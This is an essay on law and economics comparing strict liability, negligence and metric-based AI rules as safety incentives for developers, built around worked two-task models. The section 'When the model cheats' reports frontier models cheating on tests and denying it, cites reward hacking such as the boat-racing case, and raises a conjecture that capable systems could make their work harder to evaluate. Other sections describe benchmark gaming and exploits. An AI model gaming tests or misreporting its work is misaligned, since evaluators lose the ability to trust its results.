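# Liability for harm compared with metric-based rules as a safety incentive for AI developers

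## Liability after harm and rules based on measurements

Governments have two main ways to make people consider the risks they impose on others. One is liability, in which a victim sues after being harmed and a court orders the person responsible to pay. The other is safety regulation, in which a public authority sets requirements in advance and penalizes anyone who fails to meet them, whether or not an accident follows. Most dangerous activities are subject to both. For example, a trucking company must obey speed limits and can be ordered to pay damages if its trucks injure someone.

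The companies that train the most advanced AI systems face both liability for harm and rules based on measurements, but the balance between the two is unsettled. Newer AI laws rely a good deal on things an official can check, such as how much computing power went into a model or whether the company published a safety plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law Center, would rely mostly on liability. He thinks developers who had to pay for the harm their systems do would look for the right precautions themselves, without an official listing them.

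### Harm that falls on outsiders

Economists call a cost that an activity puts on people outside it an external harm, or a negative externality. In an invented example, a developer is about to release a model, and there is a 10 percent chance that criminals will use it for a fraud that costs strangers $100 million. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size) is $10 million. One more round of testing would cost $2 million and halve the chance, which would cut the expected harm by $5 million. The testing is worthwhile for society as a whole, but a developer that never pays for frauds would spend $2 million and gain nothing.

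Customers can sometimes correct this without any law. The economist Steven Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that buyers who fully understand a product's dangers will pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. But the victims of the fraud bought nothing from the developer, so they cannot pressure it by paying less.

A legislature could require the extra round of testing, or it could leave testing optional and make the developer pay the $100 million if the fraud happens. Under the second approach, the developer expects to pay $10 million if it skips the test and $7 million if it runs it ($2 million for the test plus $5 million in expected harm, half the original amount), so it has a financial reason to run the test.

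Another option, the standard one in economics textbooks, is to tax the risk itself. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that such a tax suits climate change better than AI. A ton of carbon dioxide adds a roughly calculable amount to climate risk, but tracing a particular climate harm to a particular emission is extremely hard. Weil expects the reverse with AI, where nobody can say how much risk a given training decision adds, but people will often be able to tell which system caused a harm, "though not perfectly so."

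### What happens in a lawsuit

Tort law lets one person sue another for an injury when no contract governs the matter. Its ordinary form is negligence, which makes people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care.

To recover money from a driver who knocked her down, a cyclist has to prove that he owed her a duty of care, which drivers owe to everyone on the road; that he breached that duty by driving less carefully than he should have; that the breach caused the crash; and that she suffered damage, meaning an actual loss. If the driver was texting, but she swerved so late that an attentive driver would have hit her too, her case fails on causation. If he was sober, within the speed limit and watching the road, it fails on breach, and she pays her own hospital bills. If she proves all four elements, the court orders him to pay compensatory damages, a sum equal to what she lost.

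Courts usually ask narrow questions when deciding whether a defendant breached a duty of care. Weil's 2024 magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a car crash, where a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow in AI cases. Suppose a developer does all the standard safety training, red-teaming (attacks on its own model to find weaknesses) and evaluation, and a criminal then gets around the safeguards and runs a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

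Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful, so breach is not at issue. Shavell describes this as the exception, which the law keeps mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. American lawyers call uncommon activities "abnormally dangerous" if they can put others at great risk even when the people doing them take care. Someone who blasts rock pays for the damage from flying rubble. The law treats wild animals similarly, so the owner of a pet tiger pays for the harm from its bite. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the creation of powerful and poorly understood AI systems. The law article *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* makes a similar case, on the ground that AI's own creators admit they do not know what their technology can do. This would change the law, since by Weil's account in 2024, negligence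 was the only route to liability clearly open to people harmed by AI systems.

Courts can also award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish or deter. Under established doctrine, plaintiffs must show malice or recklessness to receive them, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. Economists would instead use them to make up for the cases in which wrongdoers aren't caught. Shavell argues that if a wrongdoer is caught only one time in four, damages should be four times the harm, so that the wrongdoer pays for the full harm on average. Weil would extend this reasoning to the risk of catastrophes that no court could compensate.

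### Rules based on measurements

A metric-based rule ties rewards, permissions or penalties to measured indicators, such as a test score, an amount of computing power, a company's revenue or an auditor's checklist. Two laws now in force are examples.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them by standardized methods, including adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they judge whether a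 model has reached a dangerous level of capability and how they use outside assessors. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

These laws use compute and revenue thresholds to determine which developers have duties. The thresholds are crude proxies for danger, so the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The laws then define compliance by lists of evaluations, reports and published documents. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is the same whether the violation came before a near miss or before many deaths.

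Neither law is entirely metric-based. The European Act also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, a duty about as open-ended as "take reasonable care". Real statutes fall somewhere between purely metric-based rules and pure liability, so the distinction is less clear in practice.

### The claim

In a strict-liability case, the court assesses the harm without having to decide what the defendant should have done. So nobody has to write a list of precautions, and a defendant who thinks of a precaution unknown to officials still gains by taking it.

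*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) uses oil tankers to compare a tax with liability in a model. A shipowner can train the crew, hire a pilot boat to accompany the tanker in and out of port, or install sonar. A tax on the amount of oil carried stays the same whichever of these he does, so in the model he does none of them. If he has to pay for spills, each precaution lowers the amount he expects to pay. The state then has to measure the oil on the beach, but it doesn't have to work out how likely a spill was. The model assumes that the tax cannot take account of precautions, because they are costly to verify or are taken after the authorities have set the tax. A rule could require sonar, but not a precaution that nobody had thought of when officials wrote the rule.

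Prescriptive rules may be severely limited for AI because so much of the safety work is still unsolved research. Weil argues in his 2024 articles that such rules are good at making companies adopt established practices but poor at making them search for new ones. He adds that negligence has the same weakness, since reasonable care tends to mean whatever careful firms already do, so he insists on strict liability. He says no rules a regulator could write would guarantee safety, short of a worldwide ban on AI above some level of capability. Weil and Arnold (2025) restated the case for liability in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the panel advising California on frontier AI. They called liability proportional (the bill grows with the harm), flexible (the company picks the precautions) and fact-bound (the important decisions wait until people know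 what happened). They also warned against safe harbors (legal protections from suit for companies that meet stated requirements), which would greatly weaken the incentive to do anything the requirements leave out. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), published two months later, said that giving up on liability could leave a regulatory vacuum.

Weil wrote the first of his 2024 articles as a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who take AI risk seriously but see tort law as a useful stopgap until proper administrative regulation arrives. They doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms, and worry that strict liability would hold back innovation and that court doctrine changes too slowly to keep up with the technology.

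To address very large harms, Weil proposes punitive damages in warning cases, where a system does some harm that a court can compensate and in doing so reveals a much bigger danger. The court has to estimate that bigger danger to set the award, so somebody still has to measure the risk. Weil replies that a regulator must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must make it earlier, before any system has failed and shown how it fails. This is a fair reply, but it leaves him with a more modest claim than the one about adding up harm, at least for catastrophes. In an online discussion of his proposal, Weil has also conceded a potential "Goodhart problem" (a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it), because companies might work hard at preventing warning cases without doing much about the catastrophes those cases warn of.

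### Four things to check

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation better suits a given risk: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape suit, and how much each system costs to run.

Firms usually know their own risks better than regulators do, which favors liability. In a companion model, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all, at the level that would be right for the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little, whereas firms that face liability adjust to their own risk. This advantage shrinks when the regulator knows something that the firms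 do not. Shavell extends the model to show that firms that underestimate a danger will take too little care under liability, and that regulation can correct them. AI developers surely know their own systems better than any agency does, but they may not know how dangerous those systems are. Weil himself says that nobody currently knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

Liability gives a firm less reason to prevent harm when the firm cannot pay for all of it or might not be sued. A firm with $60 million cannot pay a $100 million judgment, so any harm beyond what it can pay costs it nothing extra. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Victims may also never sue, because they cannot trace the harm to its source or because each lost too little to bother. In Shavell's model, a firm that would cause harm *h*, has assets *y* and faces a probability *q* of suit behaves as though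 the harm were only *q* × min(*h*, *y*), the chance of a suit multiplied by the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

If the developer with the fraud problem has $60 million and an even chance of being sued, it expects to pay only $30 million for a $100 million fraud. Halving a 10 percent chance of losing $30 million is worth $1.5 million, so the developer skips the test, which costs $2 million.

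Liability saves administrative costs when harms are rare, because courts spend money only on accidents that happen, whereas inspectors are paid regardless. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Strict liability probably brings more suits than negligence, but each should cost less because nobody has to argue about reasonable care. Weil and Arnold think excessive litigation is least worrying where the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as they believe it is for extreme AI risks.

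Shavell concluded in 1984 that society had divided risks between liability and regulation fairly sensibly. Typical torts belong mainly to liability, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints as well. AI can cause both kinds of harm. A scam with identifiable victims and a solvent defendant looks like an ordinary tort. An engineered pathogen built with a model's help looks much more like the hazards that governments regulate in advance, and the damages could exhaust any company's assets.

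In the 1983 model, liability alone is best only when a suit is certain and the firm's assets cover the largest harm it could cause. If either condition fails badly enough, regulation alone does as well as the two together. In between, the best policy uses both, with a lower regulatory standard than a regulator would set without liability.

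## What a rule based on measurements leaves unrewarded

In Shavell's tanker model, a tax on cargo gives the shipowner no reason to hire a pilot boat, but it doesn't make him less careful. A reward for one particular precaution can, because he may take the time and money for it from other precautions. Economists worked out the conditions for this 35 years ago, while trying to explain why so few employers pay strictly by results.

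### Paying teachers by test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the exam. Economists at the time mostly used models in which a worker has a single task and does more of it when it pays more, so they had little to offer the opponents.

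In the two-task version, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the exam measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. Her school pays her a salary plus a bonus for each point on the exam. She likes teaching up to a point, so she would do some of both without a bonus. But the two tasks draw on the same energy, so an hour spent on one makes the next hour on the other harder. She adds effort to each task until the strain of another hour would outweigh what she gets from it.

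When the school raises the bonus, the teacher puts more hours into basic skills. Those hours make higher-order teaching more tiring, and she gets nothing extra for it, so she cuts back. The name for this shift is multitask distortion. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the bonus that serves the school best. If the exam has no random error, it is

bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of basic-skills teaching, and *B*₂ is the same for higher-order teaching. *C*₂₂ is how much harder each unit of higher-order teaching makes the next one for the teacher, and *C*₁₂ is how much harder a unit of basic-skills teaching makes it. The fraction is the amount of higher-order teaching she drops for each extra unit of basic skills. So the bonus for a unit of basic skills should equal its value minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces. If the exam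 has random error and the teacher dislikes risk, the bonus should be smaller. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

The best bonus for a measured result can be zero even if the measurement is perfectly reliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom show this with a home contractor whose attention to detail matters so much that the job is worthless without it. The homeowner can measure only whether the work finishes on time, and an hour spent on speed is as tiring as an hour spent on detail. For a flat fee, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. If there is any bonus for speed, he puts all his hours into speed, so the homeowner does best with a flat fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while commercial building contracts, where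 buyers can specify quality and check it, often do.

### A developer with two safety tasks

An AI developer also has several kinds of safety work, and a regulator can measure some of them better than others. In an invented example, which counts everything in millions of dollars, the developer puts *m* units of effort into tests for dangerous capabilities, which the regulator can score. It puts *u* units into internal security, such as protecting the model from theft, which the regulator cannot score. The expected harm and the developer's cost are

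harm = 200 − 8*m* − 10*u*

cost = (*m*² + *u*²)/2 + 0.5*mu*

Each unit of testing prevents $8 million of harm, and each unit of security prevents $10 million. Because of the squared terms, each further unit costs more than the one before. The term 0.5*mu* means that every unit of testing also adds half a million dollars to the cost of each unit of security, perhaps because both tasks need the same engineers. The developer already bears half of any harm through lost customers, a damaged reputation and some lawsuits.

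With no rule, another unit of testing saves the developer $4 million and costs it *m* + 0.5*u* million dollars. Another unit of security saves it $5 million and costs it *u* + 0.5*m* million dollars. The developer stops where the savings equal the costs, at *m* = 2 and *u* = 4. Harm is then $144 million and effort costs $14 million, for a total of $158 million.

Society bears all of the harm, so another unit of testing is worth 8 to it and another unit of security is worth 10. The total is lowest, at $144 million, when *m* = 4 and *u* = 8. The developer does half that much of each task. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the right amounts by itself, which is the attraction of liability.

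Now suppose the regulator pays a bonus of $6 million for each unit of testing. Testing is worth 10 to the developer and security is still worth only 5, so the developer raises testing to 10 units. At that level even the first unit of security costs $5 million, as much as it saves, and the developer does none. The total rises to $170 million, which is $12 million worse than having no rule. (The bonus itself is left out of the total, since it only moves money from the regulator to the developer.)

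The formula for the teacher's bonus also gives the regulator's best bonus. The developer ignores benefits to others of 4 per unit of testing and 5 per unit of security, and each extra unit of testing displaces half a unit of security, so the regulator should pay 4 − 5 × 0.5 = 1.5 per unit of testing. The developer then chooses *m* = 4 and *u* = 3, and the total is $156.5 million. That is $1.5 million more than with no bonus, while the best result would be $14 million more. Any bonus above 3 makes the total lower than it would be with no bonus.

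| Situation | Testing (*m*) | Security (*u*) | Harm | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 | 144 | 14 | 158 |
| Bonus of 1.5 per unit of testing | 4 | 3 | 138 | 18.5 | 156.5 |
| Bonus of 6 per unit of testing | 10 | 0 | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Best for society | 4 | 8 | 88 | 56 | 144 |

The large bonus lowers harm from 144 to 120, but the developer spends $50 million on testing alone to achieve this. Dividing $56 million properly between the two tasks would have lowered harm to 88. A regulator who looked only at the fall in harm would miss this and call the bonus a success.

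The distortion is worse when the unmeasured work matters more. If each unit of security prevented $16 million of harm instead of $10 million, the best bonus would be zero, and a larger one would not lower harm. The distortion also depends on whether the tasks compete. Testing might make security work cheaper, for example if testers found weaknesses that the security staff would otherwise have to look for. If the last term in the cost were −0.5*mu*, the best bonus would be 6.5, and security would improve along with testing. There seems to be no published estimate of which case better describes AI companies, and the argument against metrics depends heavily on the answer.

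Many AI rules set a minimum instead of paying a bonus, but the same calculation applies. If the regulator requires 4 units of testing, the developer does 4 and cuts security to 3. If the regulator requires 10, the developer drops security altogether.

### Exact measures and useful ones

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, judges a performance measure by two separate properties. Risk is the variation in the measure that comes from factors outside the control of the person whose pay depends on it. Distortion is the gap between the work that raises the measure and the work that serves the real objective.

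The testing score in the two-task example involves no luck, yet a big enough bonus on it raises the total to $170 million. A cruder measure that covers both tasks can do much better. Suppose outside auditors give the developer a rating that counts a unit of security as half a unit of testing, even though security prevents more harm. If the regulator pays $4 million per point, the developer does 6 units of testing and keeps security at 4, and the total falls to $150 million. Even an excessive bonus of $6 million per point gives a total of $152 million. Some luck in the auditors' rating would matter little to a company large enough to absorb it.

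The European Union and California use training compute to decide which developers have the heavier duties. A company can calculate this figure quite closely, but it is unhelpful as a safety incentive because it stays the same however much the company spends on security.

### What developers have done with AI scores

Governments have only recently attached penalties to AI measurements, so there is little record yet of developers gaming them the way hospitals and carmakers have gamed theirs. The best evidence comes from capability scores, which bring commercial rewards. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment now depended on a single website's scores.

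On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type in a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site's operators turn the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these contests and found that some companies could test many private versions of a model, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

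Scores depend partly on luck because a limited number of people vote on each model, so a company that picks the highest of 27 scores is partly picking the luckiest version. Without that luck, picking the highest score would be harmless, since the public would get the best version. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, as if it were two different ones, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

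The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. It also says that any company may test private versions, and that the two scores for the identical model lay within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that publishes its best score benefits from luck within that margin. The point about new votes is stronger, and it holds for a website that keeps polling the public. But an official who tests a model once before release has no later votes to correct the result.

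The size of the gain is unsettled. Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent simulated figures, about 100 points for 10 private versions and about 50 points for 20. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena, and LMArena has its own reputation to defend.

In another experiment, which comes closer to multitask distortion, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with the same total amount of training but different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge in place of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard. Even so, the model's developer could have devoted a fixed amount of training to the measured task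 and gained a great deal there and little elsewhere.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted to a cruder kind of gaming. As he left the company, he told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. LeCun was leaving to found a startup and criticized Meta harshly, but the substance of this complaint had become public almost as soon as Meta released the model.

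A company can also influence a score through the way it runs a test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how the research organization Epoch AI analyzed SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Changing only the software that controls the model and gives it tools moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Companies rarely disclose such settings. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, made the same complaint about the models released in early September 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of GPT-6 on published coding scores, but Marie did not trust the comparison because the companies had said so little about their methods. When settings are undisclosed, outsiders can't rule out that a company chose them to flatter its model, though the lack of disclosure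 doesn't prove that it did.

Some benchmarks give inaccurate scores even when nobody games them. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after its auditors found flawed tests in 59.4 percent of the problems they checked. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) adds that the auditors checked only 138 problems, all of which models often failed, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. The flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting correct answers, while the leaked problems raised them, and readers could not tell from a final score how large each effect was.

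Buntz mainly describes a program that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit weaknesses in the scoring of eight benchmarks for AI agents. The program scored 100 percent on six of them without solving a single task. The weaknesses aren't evidence that any developer has exploited them, but a regulator who made a license depend on one of these benchmarks would be trusting developers not to.

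These cases show that developers will work to raise a score when a lot of money depends on it, and that the score can then rise faster than the quality it is supposed to measure. None of them shows a company neglecting safety work to raise a score.

### When the model cheats

A model can also cheat on a test in ways its developer never intended. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

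Cheating by a model calls for different remedies from gaming by a company. A well-sealed test environment could keep a model from finding the answer key, but it would not stop a company from publishing the best of 27 scores. Requiring companies to disclose every version they tested could address that, but it would not prevent cheating by a model. Each problem can still make the other worse, since a company that profits from a high score has little reason to look for cheating that raises it. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates from the AI security company Gray Swan that range from under 1 percent for the best model to more than 60 percent for the worst. This suggests that developers can reduce cheating, although the lowest figure rests on only 25 test scenarios.

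Economists' reasoning about employees also applies to AI models. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), the AI system takes the teacher's place and shifts effort from what evaluators don't check to what they do. As long as the system cannot affect the tests, evaluators can reduce the problem by checking more things. The paper also contains an unproven conjecture that a sufficiently capable system could make its work harder to assess, and do so faster than evaluators could improve their tests.

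*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward that a programmer sets for an AI system to a contract with an employee. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The paper calls such mistakes in setting rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for reasons lawyers and economists already knew from contracts between people. Drafters cannot think of every situation, and whoever enforces the contract cannot verify everything that matters. Both problems apply equally to a regulator writing tests for a company.

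### What can be said for measured rules

The main advantage of rules based on measurements is that they apply before anyone is hurt, which matters most when money cannot repair the harm. The two-task example omits this advantage because it treats a dollar of harm and a dollar of cost as equally bad. A regulator who thought the harm irreparable might reasonably prefer the $6 million bonus to no rule, because the bonus cuts expected harm by $24 million, even though it wastes a lot of money.

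Weak rules also distort less than strong ones, as the small bonus in the example shows, but they achieve little, and some achieve nothing. If a law required 4 units of testing, complying would leave the developer $1.5 million worse off, after counting its share of the harm that the extra testing prevents, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation would not be enough to make it comply.

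A weak rule can even reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Both spend money on safety and earn more if the product is safer. If the government sets a low safety minimum for the adapter alone, the builder can cut its spending, knowing that the adapter will still have to reach the minimum. The finished product can then be less safe than with no rule. With suitable minimums for both companies, the product is safer and both companies can be better off. The result is purely theoretical, but it's a good reason not to assume that a weak rule does no harm.

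Broader measures are a more promising way to limit distortion. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes requiring AI systems to pass separate thresholds for several properties, so that high accuracy could not make up for poor human control. Gray Swan's public tracker, the source of the cheating rates, compares models on 17 criteria, including data protection and bias. There is no evidence yet that either approach makes developers behave better, and developers still gain nothing from work that the measures don't cover.

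Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating the tasks, so that an employer gives the easily measured work to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to someone else. A regulator could similarly have outside evaluators run the scored tests, leaving the developer's own staff free for security work. If the two tasks no longer competed at all, the best bonus in the example would rise from 1.5 to 4. Separating the tasks would not work if the developer had to pay the evaluators out of the budget for its security staff.

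How far a regulator can usefully raise the pass mark on any measure depends on the measure's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains this by treating a score as an imperfect stand-in for the true goal. Raising the pass mark keeps helping if truly excellent models are more common than very large errors, because the highest scores then mostly belong to excellent models. If very large errors are more common, the highest scores mostly result from errors, and raising the pass mark further does nothing or makes things worse.

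A regulator can find out which case applies by measuring again after the developer has stopped adjusting the model. In its reply, LMArena promised to do something similar. If a company has tested more than ten private versions at once, the site will mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. A safety regulator could retest released models on questions their developers had never seen.

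## What liability rewards under strict liability and under negligence

Retesting makes a score harder to game, but it can't reward safety work that the test leaves out. Strict liability can reward that work, and the two-task example shows how much difference this makes.

### Paying for all the harm

With no rule, the developer in that example already bears half of any harm. Suppose strict liability makes it pay the other half. Another unit of testing is then worth $8 million to the developer and another unit of security $10 million, the same as to society, and it adds effort until

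*m* + 0.5*u* = 8

*u* + 0.5*m* = 10

The solution, *m* = 4 and *u* = 8, is the best result for society. The total is $144 million, compared with $156.5 million under the regulator's best bonus for testing.

The court achieved this without learning how much security work the developer did. Testing and security still need the same engineers, but the developer now loses the full $10 million for each unit of security it gives up, so it has no reason to neglect one task for the other. This is a complete-outcome incentive, which depends on the total harm and so rewards every precaution that lowers it.

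### What has to be true

This works only if the law compensates every kind of harm, and it doesn't. Weil accepts that tort law can't deal with political disinformation, for example. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) adds that negligence law covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer.

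Victims also have to sue and prove their cases every time, and the developer has to have enough money to pay them all.

Damages have to match the harm, and they can be too high as well as too low. Suppose the developer bears a cost of one and a half times the harm, perhaps because it pays full damages and also loses customers over the same accidents. Its stakes rise to 12 and 15, and it does 6 units of testing and 12 of security. Harm falls to $32 million, but effort costs $126 million, and the total of $158 million is the same as with no rule. The developer still does two units of security for each unit of testing, which is the right proportion. An error that applies equally to all harm changes how much safety work the developer does, but not how it divides the work.

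The last condition is that the developer understands its own risks. Suppose it wrongly believes that a unit of security prevents only $5 million of harm. Under strict liability it then does about 7.3 units of testing and 1.3 of security, for a total of about $161 million. That is better than the roughly $172 million it would reach without liability, but the court cannot correct the mistake before the harm happens. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the article that Weil was answering, add that the companies most willing to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the risk, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They see this as a strong reason to add regulation.

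### Deploying more, or sooner

An accident rate depends on how carefully people do something and also on how much of it they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two liability rules treat these differently. In his model, someone who takes care *x* and engages in an activity at level *y* causes expected harm of

*y* × *l*(*x*)

where *l*(*x*) is the expected harm from each unit of activity, which falls as care rises. Society wants the benefit of the activity minus this harm to be as large as possible. Under strict liability the injurer pays the harm, so he wants exactly the same thing. Under negligence he pays nothing as long as he meets the standard of care, so he does meet it, and then he continues the activity until he gets nothing more out of it.

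Shavell describes a careful driver who goes out on a whim. However well he drives, each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk, but under negligence he has no reason to take that risk into account. Under strict liability, he has to pay for pedestrians' injuries even if he drove carefully, so he goes out only when the trip is worth more to him than the expected cost of those injuries. Businesses pass this cost on to their customers, so taxi fares rise by the expected cost of injuries to pedestrians and people take fewer taxis.

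For an AI developer, activity includes how many people get access to a model and how soon. In a hypothetical case, a developer could earn an extra $10 million by releasing a model three months early, but even with every standard precaution, the early release would add $15 million in expected harm to strangers. Under strict liability, the developer waits, because it would expect to lose $5 million by releasing early. Under negligence, it releases the model early, because it has taken reasonable care and expects to pay nothing.

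Shavell concludes that when injurers and victims are strangers and only the injurers can affect the risk, strict liability is better than negligence, which is better than no liability. Under negligence, a court can make up some of the difference from strict liability by requiring more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, which makes the activity more expensive and so discourages it.

The conclusion changes when victims can also affect the risk. People who know that a court will compensate them have less reason to limit their exposure, and Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and losses gives both sides the right incentives. The choice of rule then depends on whose activity matters more. He thinks this may explain why the law reserves strict liability for activities like blasting and keeping wild animals, where the injurer does something unusual and the victims are going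 about their lives. That description fits the victims of an engineered pathogen well, but it fits a company that loses money after giving an AI agent access to its bank account less well.

The difference between strict liability and negligence also matters less when the victims are customers who understand the risk, since they count it as part of the price. In Shavell's model, the two rules then work equally well. If customers misjudge the risk, only strict liability leads them to buy the right amount.

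Ramakrishnan doubts that courts applying negligence overlook the choice to engage in an activity. Weil argues in a July 2026 manuscript that some failures come from behavior that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, so a court would find no precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a danger can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In an English case from 1951, a judge wrote that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's misbehavior was impossible to prevent. The developers all said that they had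 taken reasonable precautions.

This answer is good for a model that nobody should have released. It is less convincing for the early release, where the model is worth having and the only question is whether three months of extra profit justify the extra danger. Ramakrishnan concedes that few judges would let a jury fault a truck driver for taking a longer route because it was prettier. He expects judges to be stricter with AI developers because social custom excuses ordinary driving but not risky releases. He may be right, but custom could change as such releases become routine.

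### The precautions a court can see

A second weakness of negligence is that it can skew how the developer divides its effort. To decide whether the developer took reasonable care, the court has to examine particular precautions, and some are easier to examine than others. Suppose that in the two-task example the court can judge testing but not security, and sets the standard of care at 4 units of testing, the best amount for society. If the developer meets the standard, it bears only the half of the harm that it would bear even without liability, and its own costs come to $87.5 million. If it falls short, it pays for all the harm, and its costs are at least $144 million. It therefore does the 4 units of testing and cuts security to 3, as it would under a rule requiring that much testing.

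| Rule | Testing (*m*) | Security (*u*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 | 158 |
| Strict liability, all conditions met | 4 | 8 | 144 |
| Negligence, court judges testing only, standard of 4 | 4 | 3 | 156.5 |
| Negligence, court judges testing only, standard of 10 | 10 | 0 | 170 |
| Negligence, court judges both tasks correctly | 4 | 8 | 144 |

A standard of 4 gives the same result as the regulator's best bonus, and no other standard for testing alone does better. A standard of 10 has the same effect as the $6 million bonus. This complicates Shavell's suggestion that courts should demand extra care to make up for their lack of control over activity. If the extra care displaces work that the court can't judge, it may do more harm than good. But if the court could judge both tasks, negligence would do as well as strict liability in this example. So negligence is a metric-based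 rule to the extent that the court can judge only part of the developer's work.

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat breaking a safety law as even stronger evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards therefore already have legal force in the United States. A developer that wants to avoid liability will pay close attention to what those standards list.

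Much of the argument in a liability suit can be about testing, as one of the first suits over a chatbot shows. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, has sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint also alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could release GPT-4o before a rival. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed, and it cites its published safety scorecard.

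A court can still learn more than a scorecard would show. The Raine complaint also alleges that OpenAI's chief executive overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and a court can examine that claim through witnesses and internal documents. Because the case comes after the harm, the court can also concentrate on whatever went wrong. If thieves steal a model and use it to attack a hospital, the lawyers will ask about the developer's security, even if no regulator ever scored it. The two-task example leaves this out, so it probably overstates how much negligence resembles a test score.

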